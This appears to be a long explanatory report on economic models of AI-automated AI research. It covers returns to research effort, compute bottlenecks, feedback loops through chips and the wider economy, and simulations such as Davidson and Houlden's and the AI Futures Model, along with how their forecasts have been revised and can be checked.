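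After full automation, the outcome depends on how quickly P rises as AI improves. Trammell describes three cases. If P keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If P rises more slowly than that, but faster than research gets harder, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If P rises only enough to offset the growing difficulty, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

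These cases are easy to compare if P grows as A^φ. Once P limits progress, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λφ − β), so progress accelerates only if φ × r is above 1. The table uses λ = 1 and β = 0.72, so r = 1.39, and it assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The last row adds a case in which P doesn't keep up with the growing difficulty.

| Rise in P with each doubling of A | φ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Thousandfold gain in A |
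|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 82% | 22 months |
| 80% | 0.85 | 91% | 31 months |
| 65% | 0.72 | 100% | 45 months |
| 41% | 0.5 | 116% | 98 months |

In this model, an r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient. Forecasters need an estimate of φ as well as the historical estimates of r, and hardly anyone has studied φ.

Trammell argues that adding chips would not let a company try every possible setting of a model's parameters at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each parameter were a single bit. With today's technology, a device that stored them all would be so large that light would need longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

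Two more realistic limits apply to AI research. Experiments contain computations that must wait for earlier ones, which Trammell calls serial depth. If 10 days of a 100-day project consist of such a chain, no number of researchers can finish the project in less than 10 days. Extra chips allow more experiments to run in parallel, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens the chain. Researchers also have to coordinate by making plans that don't overlap, learning from one another's results and fitting their work together.

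### Better teams and better researchers

Trammell accepts that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects the switch from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-off rise in P. There would still be a limit, which a growing population of AI researchers could eventually reach. A developer could also run fewer copies at higher speed, which would reduce the need for coordination but would not make experiments faster.

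Similarity between copies is also a drawback, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human ones, but says they are much less varied today.

AI researchers can become smarter as well as more numerous. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments. Better taste lets the same experimental compute produce more progress. *TasteVal* estimates that this benefit doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One version of the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, had used about 8 points. With the new figure, the share of simulations in which improvements in taste alone produce a singularity rises from 51% to 88%.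 This result depends on taste continuing to improve at its recent rate, and on the simulation's other assumptions.

In Tadepalli's model, by contrast, gains in capability alone can't sustain even exponential growth, because the number of AI researchers stays fixed. But the model leaves out superhuman taste. Such taste would also ease Trammell's limit, since a team that chooses the right experiment sooner needs fewer parallel attempts. Each round would then bring a larger gain, but the chosen experiment would still take time to run.

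Trammell proposes measuring the limit directly, by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period. He suggests the problem of improving the training efficiency of NanoGPT, a small language model. Suppose teams of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents raised efficiency by 4%, 8%, 16% and 17%. Up to 1,000 agents, each tenfold increase in team size would double the gain, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.3. Beyond 1,000, extra agents would add almost nothing. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether P had risen.

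The experiment would have to separate the effect of duplicated work from that of ideas getting harder to find, because a larger team gets further in the same time and so faces harder problems. Comparing how long each team takes to reach the same improvement would reduce this problem. The history of past improvements could also help by showing which ideas depended on earlier ones and which could have been found at the same time. Even a clear result might not carry over to the largest models, because NanoGPT trains in minutes and agents can test an idea on it almost immediately.

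## Adding chips and the wider economy

A company with a fixed stock of chips can speed up its research only by using those chips better. But AI companies keep buying chips, and AI systems may eventually design the chips, build them and earn the money that pays for them. Each of these activities adds a feedback loop. These loops are slower than the software loop, but they could let progress accelerate even if better software alone cannot sustain the acceleration.

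### Four loops and their delays

In the software loop, a round that includes training a new model takes months. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (chip-making machines). A better design helps only after factories start producing it, which usually takes years. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought gives this loop the longest delay, because it requires building factories, and expects AI to automate it last.

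In the economic loop, AI earns money that buys more chips to run AI. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run, does the work of an office worker and earns $20 an hour. Each hour of its work would pay for ten more chip-hours, though the price of such work would presumably fall as chips multiplied. Each round of the loop lasts as long as it takes to sell the work, order chips and install them. This can be fairly quick while factories have spare capacity, but after that the loop is limited by the speed of chip production.

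### When the loops add up to an explosion

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats the loops as a single network of research sectors. Better software increases the number of AI workers available for chip research, and better chips do the same for software research. Higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive, meaning super-exponential, if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

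A simplified version with two sectors shows how the condition works. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and H the computing power that a dollar buys. If spending on chips stays constant, the number of AI workers is proportional to S × H. AI does a share f of the research tasks in each sector, and doubling the number of AI workers multiplies research effort there by 2^f. If the AI workforce grows at a rate g, software can keep growing at r_S × f_S × g and chip technology at r_H × f_H × g, where r is each sector's returns to research effort. The workforce itself grows at the sum of these two rates, so growth accelerates when

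r_S × f_S + r_H × f_H > 1

Suppose r is 0.8 for software and 5 for chips. If AI does all of the software research and none of the chip research, the sum is 0.8 and progress slows down. If AI also does 5% of the chip research, the sum is 0.8 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.05. An AI workforce that doubles every year would then produce 0.8 doublings of software efficiency and 0.25 doublings of chip technology a year, slightly more than the one doubling it needs to keep growing at that rate. Automating 5% of chip research could not sustain acceleration by itself either, because the sum would be only 0.25.

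Even past the threshold, the explosion can be slow. If no work is duplicated, each doubling of the workforce in this example eventually takes 0.6% less time than the one before. With 20% of chip research automated, each doubling takes 9% less time, and with all of it automated, 44% less.

The economic loop adds a third term. If spending on chips rises in line with output, and AI does 5% of the tasks in ordinary production, the term is 5% of labour's share of income, or 0.03 if that share is 60%. This excludes any extra investment in other machinery. The loops' strengths add because all the sectors use the same AI workers. If two sectors helped only each other, their strengths would multiply, so 2 and 0.4 would give 0.8 and no explosion.

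In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that the long-run growth rate doubles once AI does 8% of the tasks in every sector, and that growth becomes explosive at 13%. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

The simplified sum gives a similar threshold. With Chan and colleagues' average r of 1.39 for software, 5 for chips and 0.6 for production, the total at full automation is about 7, so automating a seventh of all tasks, or 14%, is enough. Chips account for most of that total. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain that the 5 comes from comparing chip efficiency with the number of semiconductor researchers, which has grown only a fifth as fast. The estimate is valid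 only if the industry gained nothing from discoveries made elsewhere. If the true value were 2.5, the threshold would rise to 22%.

### A singularity within six years

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity occurs within six years. They write in their column that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. A simulation that starts at this pace doesn't need much acceleration to reach a singularity within years. Davidson and colleagues also warn that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach a singularity.

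The 5% may matter less than it seems. In the simplified sum, software with an r of 1.39 passes the threshold without the other sectors, which add only about 0.28. With the chess program's r of 0.83, the other sectors are needed to pass the threshold, but the total is only 1.11, so the acceleration is slight.

The simulation leaves out bottlenecks by assuming an elasticity of substitution (sigma) of 1 between tasks. With a sigma below 1, a given percentage increase in AI workers raises research effort by less as the AI workforce grows, which Davidson and colleagues call "endogenous dampening". For example, suppose sigma is ½ and AI and people start out contributing equally to research. A 1% increase in AI workers at first raises research effort by 0.5%. Once there are ten times as many AI workers, another 1% raises it by only 0.09%. In the sum above, f has fallen from 0.5 to 0.09, and an explosion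 that depended on the higher value would die out.

Automating more tasks raises f again. Davidson and colleagues show that an explosion is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The six-year figure is therefore best read as a result for an economy without bottlenecks. They call the calibration illustrative.

### What Forethought's odds rest on

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives rough odds for each loop. These odds apply after full automation and assume that regulation and other human obstacles don't interfere.

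| Loop | Estimate of r | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Robustly above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The software figure is based on the same efficiency data as other estimates of r, with adjustments for new capabilities and scarce compute. For chip technology, Forethought started with an r of 5 for all research inputs and cut it to 3 because it assumed that labour makes up 60% of those inputs. It then roughly doubled the figure, because better chips also let a company train more capable systems, and lowered it to about 4 because easy improvements run out. Finally, it reduced the figure by an unspecified amount to account for the view of experts who believe that current chip technology is nearing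 its limits.

A 65% chance that r exceeds 1 is surprisingly low if r is "comfortably above 1". Even if the final central estimate were only 2, a 35% chance of falling below 1 would imply a 90% interval from about 0.1 to 39, assuming a lognormal distribution. The 65% must reflect broad doubts about the method or about how long past returns will last.

The figure for chip production depends mostly on an argument about returns to scale. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, which gives an r of 1, and any improvement in the robots raises r further. Scarce raw materials would lower r, but Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past.

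The combined odds allow for shared causes of failure. Forethought reasons that if extra intelligence turned out to be of little use in research, every loop would suffer. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one would be strong enough alone would be over 82% for software and chip technology, and over 96% for all three. Forethought's figures are lower, even though weak loops can also add up to a strong one.

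The loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest, so even with a 90% chance that progress accelerates when all the loops are running, the first new factories could still take a long time to arrive. Forethought's odds also don't independently support the 2026 paper, because Forethought took its framework from mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of that paper's authors.

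### Automating research or automating production

Economists reached similar conditions earlier, but for the economy as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) distinguishes a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in a finite time (a finite-time singularity).

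Automating all production of goods leads to Type I if technology keeps improving. Output then equals technology times capital. Ignoring wear and tear, its growth rate is the rate at which technology improves, plus the share of output invested multiplied by the output per unit of capital. If technology improves by 2% a year, people invest 20% of output and each dollar of capital produces 25 cents a year, output grows by 7% a year. After 35 years, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents a year and output grows by 12% a year.

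Automating research can lead to Type II, and partial automation may be enough if sigma is 1. In the form that Trammell and Korinek give, the condition is

ξ / (1 − α) > β

Here α is capital's share in production, ξ is how strongly research responds to more capital, and β is the idea-difficulty parameter. Dividing by 1 − α captures the economic loop, in which output pays for capital that produces more output. (Trammell found an error in the original proof by Aghion and colleagues and supplied a correct one. The condition itself did not change.)

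This condition is hard for the economy as a whole to meet. The returns to research are about ⅓, so β is 3 if no work is duplicated. With α at ⅓, even fully automated research gives only 1.5 on the left side. Capital's share in production would also have to rise above two-thirds. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if it did not, automating research would raise long-run growth in income per person only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. With population growing by 1% a year, that is a rise from 0.33% to 0.5%. Growth could still be much faster for a while as capital poured into research.

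Davidson and colleagues get a much lower threshold mainly because they separate software and chips, where returns to research have been high, from the rest of the economy. This separation makes sense if AI workers drive growth, since software and chips determine how many of them there are. The result therefore depends on those high returns continuing.

Trammell and Korinek have more confidence in the effect of automating production, because once machines can build machines, growth no longer depends on a growing human workforce. Output could grow quickly even with limited natural resources. If land and other fixed resources earned 5% of income and machines earned the rest, technology that improved by 1% a year would sustain output growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when capital earns a third of income. Resources could limit growth more tightly later.

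### The case for ordinary growth

The opposing argument is that the Baumol effect applies to the whole economy, so the tasks that are hardest to improve limit overall growth. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Power stations, by comparison, have improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much they can improve.

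Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on these "weak links". If tasks that make up a share s of the economy became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy. With a sigma of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only 2%. With their preferred sigma of 0.3, infinite productivity in a third of the economy, which covers roughly half of all paid work, would raise output by 18%. The second result is very sensitive to sigma. The gain is 50% at a sigma of 0.5, and output more than triples at 0.75.

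They also simulated an economy in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth. If all machines instead improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

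Even in the slow scenario, growth eventually approaches 19% a year, though this takes a very long time. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number that must exceed 1 for an explosion. It is 0.95 in the slow scenario and 2.06 in the fast one. Because 0.95 is so close to 1, a small error in the slow scenario could change its eventual outcome, but would hardly affect the next few decades.

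The inputs are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks each industry had automated and in what year, a step they call "heroic". Under their original estimates, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers across US business. If automation was half as fast as estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

The more basic question is whether AI will automate tasks at rates similar to those of the past. In their model, when the split of income between capital and labour is stable, income per person grows at the rate at which workers improve plus x / (1 − σ), where x is the rate at which the share of tasks still done by people shrinks. If workers improve by 0.5% a year and σ is 0.3, an x of 2% gives growth of about 3.4%. Growth of 30% would need an x of about 21%. In the simulation, x started at 4% for the computer industry,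 the faster of the two precedents. An explosion would need x to keep rising, which is similar to Davidson and colleagues' requirement that automation be "sufficiently fast".

AI can progress very fast while the whole economy grows slowly. A shortage of nurses or electricians limits national income but has little direct effect on software research. Trammell and Korinek note that an explosion starting in research would give little warning in economic data, so ordinary growth figures cannot rule one out. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers forward. An economy cannot grow much faster until nearly all of its links improve, but someone could do harm by breaking just one, for example by using a powerful AI system to hack the financial system.

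## Simulating a whole trajectory

A threshold such as r > 1 determines whether progress accelerates after full automation, but not how far AI improves or how long that takes. Forecasting those also requires the initial pace of progress and the level at which it stops. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add both to Jones's equation and simulate the path with a fixed stock of chips. They estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years of progress do.

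Each of these years means a year of AI progress at the recent overall pace, from chips and software combined. Going from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took three such years, and going from ChatGPT to o3 took another three.

### The four inputs

The simulation begins when a developer deploys AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. The first input is how much this speeds up software progress compared with 2020–2024. Surveys of AI researchers produced estimates of 10, 21 and 28 times, depending on how the question was asked. A simple economic model implies 15 times, because having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8-fold (30^0.3) and thinking 30 times faster adds a further 5.5-fold speedup (30^0.5), which multiplies the first. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower range, from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, because weaker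 AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.

The second input is r, the returns to research effort. Davidson and Houlden start from the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and adjust it by judgement to a median of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The third input is how strongly progress responds to more research labour when compute for experiments stays fixed. They call it p, but this report uses q to distinguish it from the growth exponent. It equals the duplication parameter, 0.6, times labour's share of research effort, 0.5, which gives a median of 0.3, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6. Multiplying the two assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, so scarce compute slows research but never caps it.

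The last input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations, while a human brain uses about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would bring a 10,000-fold gain, give or take a factor of 100. They then list ways to beat the brain, such as more training data (10 to 100,000 times), better data (3 to 300 times) and better learning algorithms (3 to 30 times). For the full list, the low guesses multiply to about 10^4 and the high ones to about 10^14. They cut the high figure to 10^10, partly because some gains may be counted twice. Combined with the gain from matching the brain, this gives a total factor of 10^6 to 10^16. Since the effective compute behind AI has grown about tenfold a year, they count this as 6 to 16 years of progress.

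### One run by hand

The model moves forward one software doubling at a time. "Software" here doubles whenever it improves by as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would be worth. After each doubling,

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(q × (1/r − 1))

and r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero at the limit.

The median inputs are a speed-up of 8, r = 1.2, q = 0.3 and a limit 11 years of overall progress away. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so the first doubling after full automation takes three-eighths of a month, or 11.4 days. They also assume that software accounts for half of recent progress. Four software doublings are therefore worth half a year of overall progress, so a full year is worth eight and the limit is 88 doublings away. The second doubling takes 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)) = 0.966 times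 as long as the first, or 11.0 days, and r drops by 1.2/88, to 1.186.

| Software doublings | Years of overall progress | Months since full automation | r | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11 days |
| 8 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.09 | 9 days |
| 16 | 2 | 5.0 | 0.98 | 9 days |
| 24 | 3 | 7.3 | 0.87 | 10 days |
| 32 | 4 | 10.3 | 0.76 | 14 days |
| 40 | 5 | 15.1 | 0.65 | 27 days |
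| 48 | 6 | 26.4 | 0.55 | 79 days |

r falls below 1 after 15 doublings. At that point software is improving about 11 times as fast as it did before automation, and from then on it slows down. The first twelve months bring 35.5 doublings, or 4.4 years of progress.

Most of that comes from the initial jump. If software kept doubling every 11.4 days, the year would bring 4.0 years of progress. Without a limit, r would stay at 1.2 and the same inputs would give a singularity after 11 months. So the result depends heavily on there being a limit, but less on its exact position, as the next table shows. Each row changes one input and leaves the others at their medians.

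| Change | Progress in the first year | Time to make three years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 years | 7.3 months |
| Limit 6 years away | 3.4 years | 9.3 months |
| Limit 16 years away | 5.2 years | 6.9 months |
| Initial speed-up of 2 | 1.1 years | 29 months |
| Initial speed-up of 32 | 6.7 years | 1.8 months |

Varying the limit across its whole range changes the time needed for three years of progress by about a third. Varying the initial speed-up across its range changes that time 16-fold, because doubling the initial speed-up doubles the speed of everything afterwards.

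The limit matters much more for the extreme outcomes. If r starts at 2.4 and the limit is 11 years of progress away, AI makes ten years of progress in under six months. If the limit is only six years of progress away, making ten years of progress is impossible.

### Where the probabilities come from

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Davidson and Houlden ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing the inputs at random many times, as Tadepalli does. They drew the distance to the limit from a uniform distribution and the other three inputs from log-uniform distributions, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 was as likely as one between 16 and 32.

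The first column below shows their results. The second shows a comparison that needs no simulation. It uses the same range for the initial speed-up but removes the feedback loop and the limit, so software progress continues at its first-day pace. Making three years of progress in one year then requires a speed-up of at least 6, and 60% of the range lies above that.

| Outcome | Full simulation | Constant pace |
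|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The two headline figures barely change if recursive self-improvement stops after the first day. In the full simulation, the loop speeds up some runs, while a low r or a nearby limit slows down others, and over a year these effects roughly cancel. The loop has a larger effect on short bursts, doubling the chance of three years of progress in four months. The 60% therefore depends more on the initial speed-up than on the loop, and the main evidence for that speed-up is researchers' guesses about a situation none of them has been in.

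Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They conclude more broadly that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as recent progress and might be more than 10 times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a change of paradigm. Adding time to retrain models barely changed the results, since retraining makes both slowdowns and accelerations more gradual.

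### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, along with a takeoff forecast based on a series of milestones from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. For each step between milestones, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help, and how many times faster AI would make the work at the start and end of the step. Suppose people alone would need four years for a step, and AI multiplies the pace by 5 at the start and by 25 at the end. If the multiplier rises by the same percentage with each unit of work, the step takes 4.8 months.

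Davidson and Houlden report that the median forecast was eight months from the superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher. By their rough calculation, their own model gives about a 20% chance of a faster transition.

In December 2025 the same group replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model's central quantity is research taste, which here covers both choosing experiments and learning from them. Research effort equals taste multiplied by the rate at which a company can run experiments, and that rate depends on coding labour and compute. Once AI has automated coding, more coding labour adds little because compute limits how fast experiments can run, but better taste still increases research effort.

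If each doubling of software efficiency brings m doublings of taste and nothing else improves, progress accelerates when m is greater than the idea-difficulty parameter, β. The modellers call this a taste-only singularity. The condition m > β is the usual threshold with taste in place of the number of researchers.

With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, the median run falls short of the threshold. Through taste alone, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last, whereas in the AI 2027 forecast each took about 30% less time. If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take 22 months at the median run's ratio and 8 months at AI 2027's. The runs vary widely. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of them, and 17% are at least as aggressive as AI 2027. *TasteVal*'s later measurements would raise the 38% to well above half.

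| | Davidson and Houlden | AI 2027 takeoff forecast | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Full automation of AI research | Superhuman coder | Present-day AI |
| Research taste | Converted into extra researchers | Appears in the milestones | A separate variable |
| Compute for experiments | Separate input, held fixed | Held fixed | Separate input that grows |
| Partial automation | Only in a variant | Speed-up interpolated between milestones | Same equations throughout |

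Partial automation is easy to model incorrectly. With median settings, the old AI 2027 timelines model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new one predicts December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of the coding. The old model had a bug in how it interpolated the speed-ups between present-day AI and the superhuman coder, and it did not properly account for ideas getting harder to find. Including compute for experiments in the model added about another year. The modellers say such changes shifted their views more than new evidence did.

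Davidson and Houlden also modeled a variant with partial automation, in which the speed-up phases in over five years. This variant raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17% to 32%, mostly because they also gave it a higher r and a more distant limit to suit the earlier start. Davidson has since said that the gradual version gives a slower takeoff when the inputs are unchanged.

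Two other simulations, Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 and Epoch AI's GATE, cover more of the economy behind AI. Davidson's model includes research on chips and growing spending on them. Both simulations use a comparison with the human brain to estimate how much training compute full automation requires, then automate research task by task as AI approaches that level. Davidson's 2023 settings put human-level AI in 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms, and puts GATE's median at 2034. Davidson and Epoch AI don't claim that their models describe the period after full automation well.

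### Revising a forecast by discarding runs

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times in 2026. One milestone it tracks is the automated coder, AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed the method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They now date the automated coder mainly by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to the milestone. They also accounted for the time needed to train models on new algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

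The largest revision came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that overall AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance. They kept the equations and discarded every run that did not match the estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for AI that can replace all human researchers was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the median date became later, because those runs were accelerating less steeply than the others. They all now expect this AI in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

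Discarding runs that don't match an observation is a sound way to learn about the inputs if the equations are right. But when fewer than 40 runs in 1,000 match, the equations themselves become doubtful, and the surviving runs may match for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues looked for the problem but reached no firm conclusion. They also checked the result against simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates in the second half of 2027, with the latest in mid-2028. These extrapolations give some support to the general direction of the result, but less to a date as early as February.

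The observation is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3. One sceptic of intelligence explosions, quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), wrote that the redacted assessment "is missing too much". A modeller who instead filtered on OpenAI's records of real internal work would keep the slow runs. In those records, which Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the length of task that OpenAI's AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than in the AI 2027 scenario.

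### Guesses that come out looking like measurements

Readers of Davidson and Houlden's paper objected that its formality hides how little anyone knows about the inputs. One asked why, if better data could make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient, it couldn't make it 3,000 or three million times as efficient. Known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. Most people who see the "about 60%" figure won't learn that it rests partly on such guesses.

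Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that the paper is long because estimating the inputs is hard. He argued that without the simulation, the same guesses would remain, but nobody could see what they imply or substitute their own. He conceded that a much wider range for the limits of software would be fair. He also dropped the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its aim.

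Another reader noticed that the product of the high guesses was larger than the paper had first stated, so Davidson reran the simulation with the upper end of the range a million times higher. The chance of three years of progress in one barely changed. The chance of ten years rose from about 15% to about 25%, and the chance of 15 years within four months rose from about zero to about 10%. False precision is therefore a much bigger problem for the extreme outcomes than for the moderate one. The 60% chance of three years in one is sensitive to a different guess, the initial speed-up.

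A second objection is that the model counts every improvement as extra copies of a researcher, when perhaps no number of ordinary researchers could achieve in a month what a superhuman one could. Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from smarter AI, and explained how the model tries to capture this by converting gains in ability into extra researchers. If one step up in ability speeds up research by 50%, and tripling the number of researchers would do the same, the model counts the step as a tripling. After 5.7 such steps, research is ten times as fast and the model counts about 500 times as many researchers. Even if 500 times as many people could not produce that speed-up, the model's estimate of the speed-up is right as long as each step in ability keeps speeding up research by 50%.

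The reply narrows the objection to whether steps beyond the human range are worth as much as those within it, and no one has data on that. Davidson thought they might be worth more, because the first system to pass every human would find many ideas that nobody before it could have reached. But he also found signs that he had given ability too much weight. His inputs imply that ten times the effective training compute makes researchers four times as productive, while a calculation from other people's estimates gave 2.2 times as productive.

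The AI Futures modellers think research taste is a much more natural unit than a count of parallel workers. But the evidence for their unit has the same gap, because they estimate the value of taste from the difference between median and top human researchers and then extrapolate beyond the top researchers.

### Checks to run on a simulation

The quickest check is to switch off the feedback, as above, and see how much of the result remains. If most of it does, the forecast depends on its starting conditions, even if its equations include recursive self-improvement.

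One way to test a simulation is to hold AI's contribution constant. If AI permanently doubles research effort and ideas keep getting harder to find, growth should jump and then drift back towards its old rate. In the old AI 2027 timelines model, growth would have stayed high forever. The modellers only later realised they had assumed this.

A simulation should also correlate inputs that share a cause. Thirty times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast amount to 900 times the labour. If we treat faster thinking like extra researchers, this speeds up progress 2.8-fold when q is 0.15, 7.7-fold when it is 0.3 and 59-fold when it is 0.6. Davidson and Houlden draw q and the initial speed-up separately, so some of their runs combine a 32-fold initial speed-up with a q too low to be likely to produce it. If the two were correlated, the runs with the largest initial speed-ups would also tend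 to have the strongest feedback, which would make extreme outcomes more common.

The simulation does not sample every assumption. For example, the run worked by hand counted 35.5 software doublings as 4.4 years of progress by assuming that software produced half of recent progress. If software produced two-thirds, a year of progress would equal six doublings, and the same 35.5 would count as 5.9 years.

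A dated forecast can be graded if someone fixes the measure in advance. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on their quantitative measures was about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and in July they raised this to about 75%. In November, however, the estimated speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offers an eight-parameter alternative to the AI Futures Model, which had 33 parameters at the time. The smaller model predicts more than 99% automation of AI research in late 2032, even without full automation of coding or superhuman taste. This suggests that forecasting very powerful AI in the early 2030s did not require the larger model's extra detail. But the smaller model takes the early-2026 trends in compute and algorithms as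 given, so its agreement with a larger model does not make the forecast reliable if those trends change.

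## Checking a model against what AI companies report

Forecasters can fit very different models to the same record of AI progress, so the most useful observations are those for which the models make different predictions. Suppose a company's AI systems start improving twice as fast. The cause could be extra staff and chips, one unusually good invention, or AI speeding up its own development. The table lists what an observer would expect to see in each case.

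| Cause | Pace of progress afterwards | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| More staff and chips | Keeps rising only if these inputs grow ever faster | Better AI makes little difference to research output |
| One-off invention | Rises once, then settles or drifts back | Rivals speed up when they adopt the invention |
| Self-sustaining feedback | Keeps rising even if staff and chips stop growing | Each AI upgrade raises research output by a large enough amount |
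| Feedback with a bottleneck | Rises, then levels off | Spending shifts towards the scarce input |
| Narrow feedback | Rises for tasks that are easy to check | Open-ended work improves much less |

Even a clear answer would describe only the present, since measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or exclude a singularity, as Ord warned.

### How much an upgrade has to help

Cunningham and colleagues derive a threshold for self-sustaining feedback that applies even while people do part of the research. They follow a small improvement around the loop and multiply the responses it causes. Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs if

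r × u × v > 1

Here r is the returns to research effort, u is how strongly AI capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, and v is how strongly research effort responds to AI capability. The fully automated model assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, so u × v equals 1 and only r matters. With partial automation, someone has to measure u and v.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and the supply of chips have all roughly tripled each year. To estimate u, they compared the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of models trained with different amounts of compute. They found that scores rise about 4.5 points with each doubling of compute, and assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The loop is therefore self-sustaining if a gain of 4.5 points at least doubles research effort.

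In their units, u is 6.5, so v must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. They describe this as 15% more research effort per index point, though the exact figure with compounding is 17%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if that upgrade had made its research about 15% more productive.

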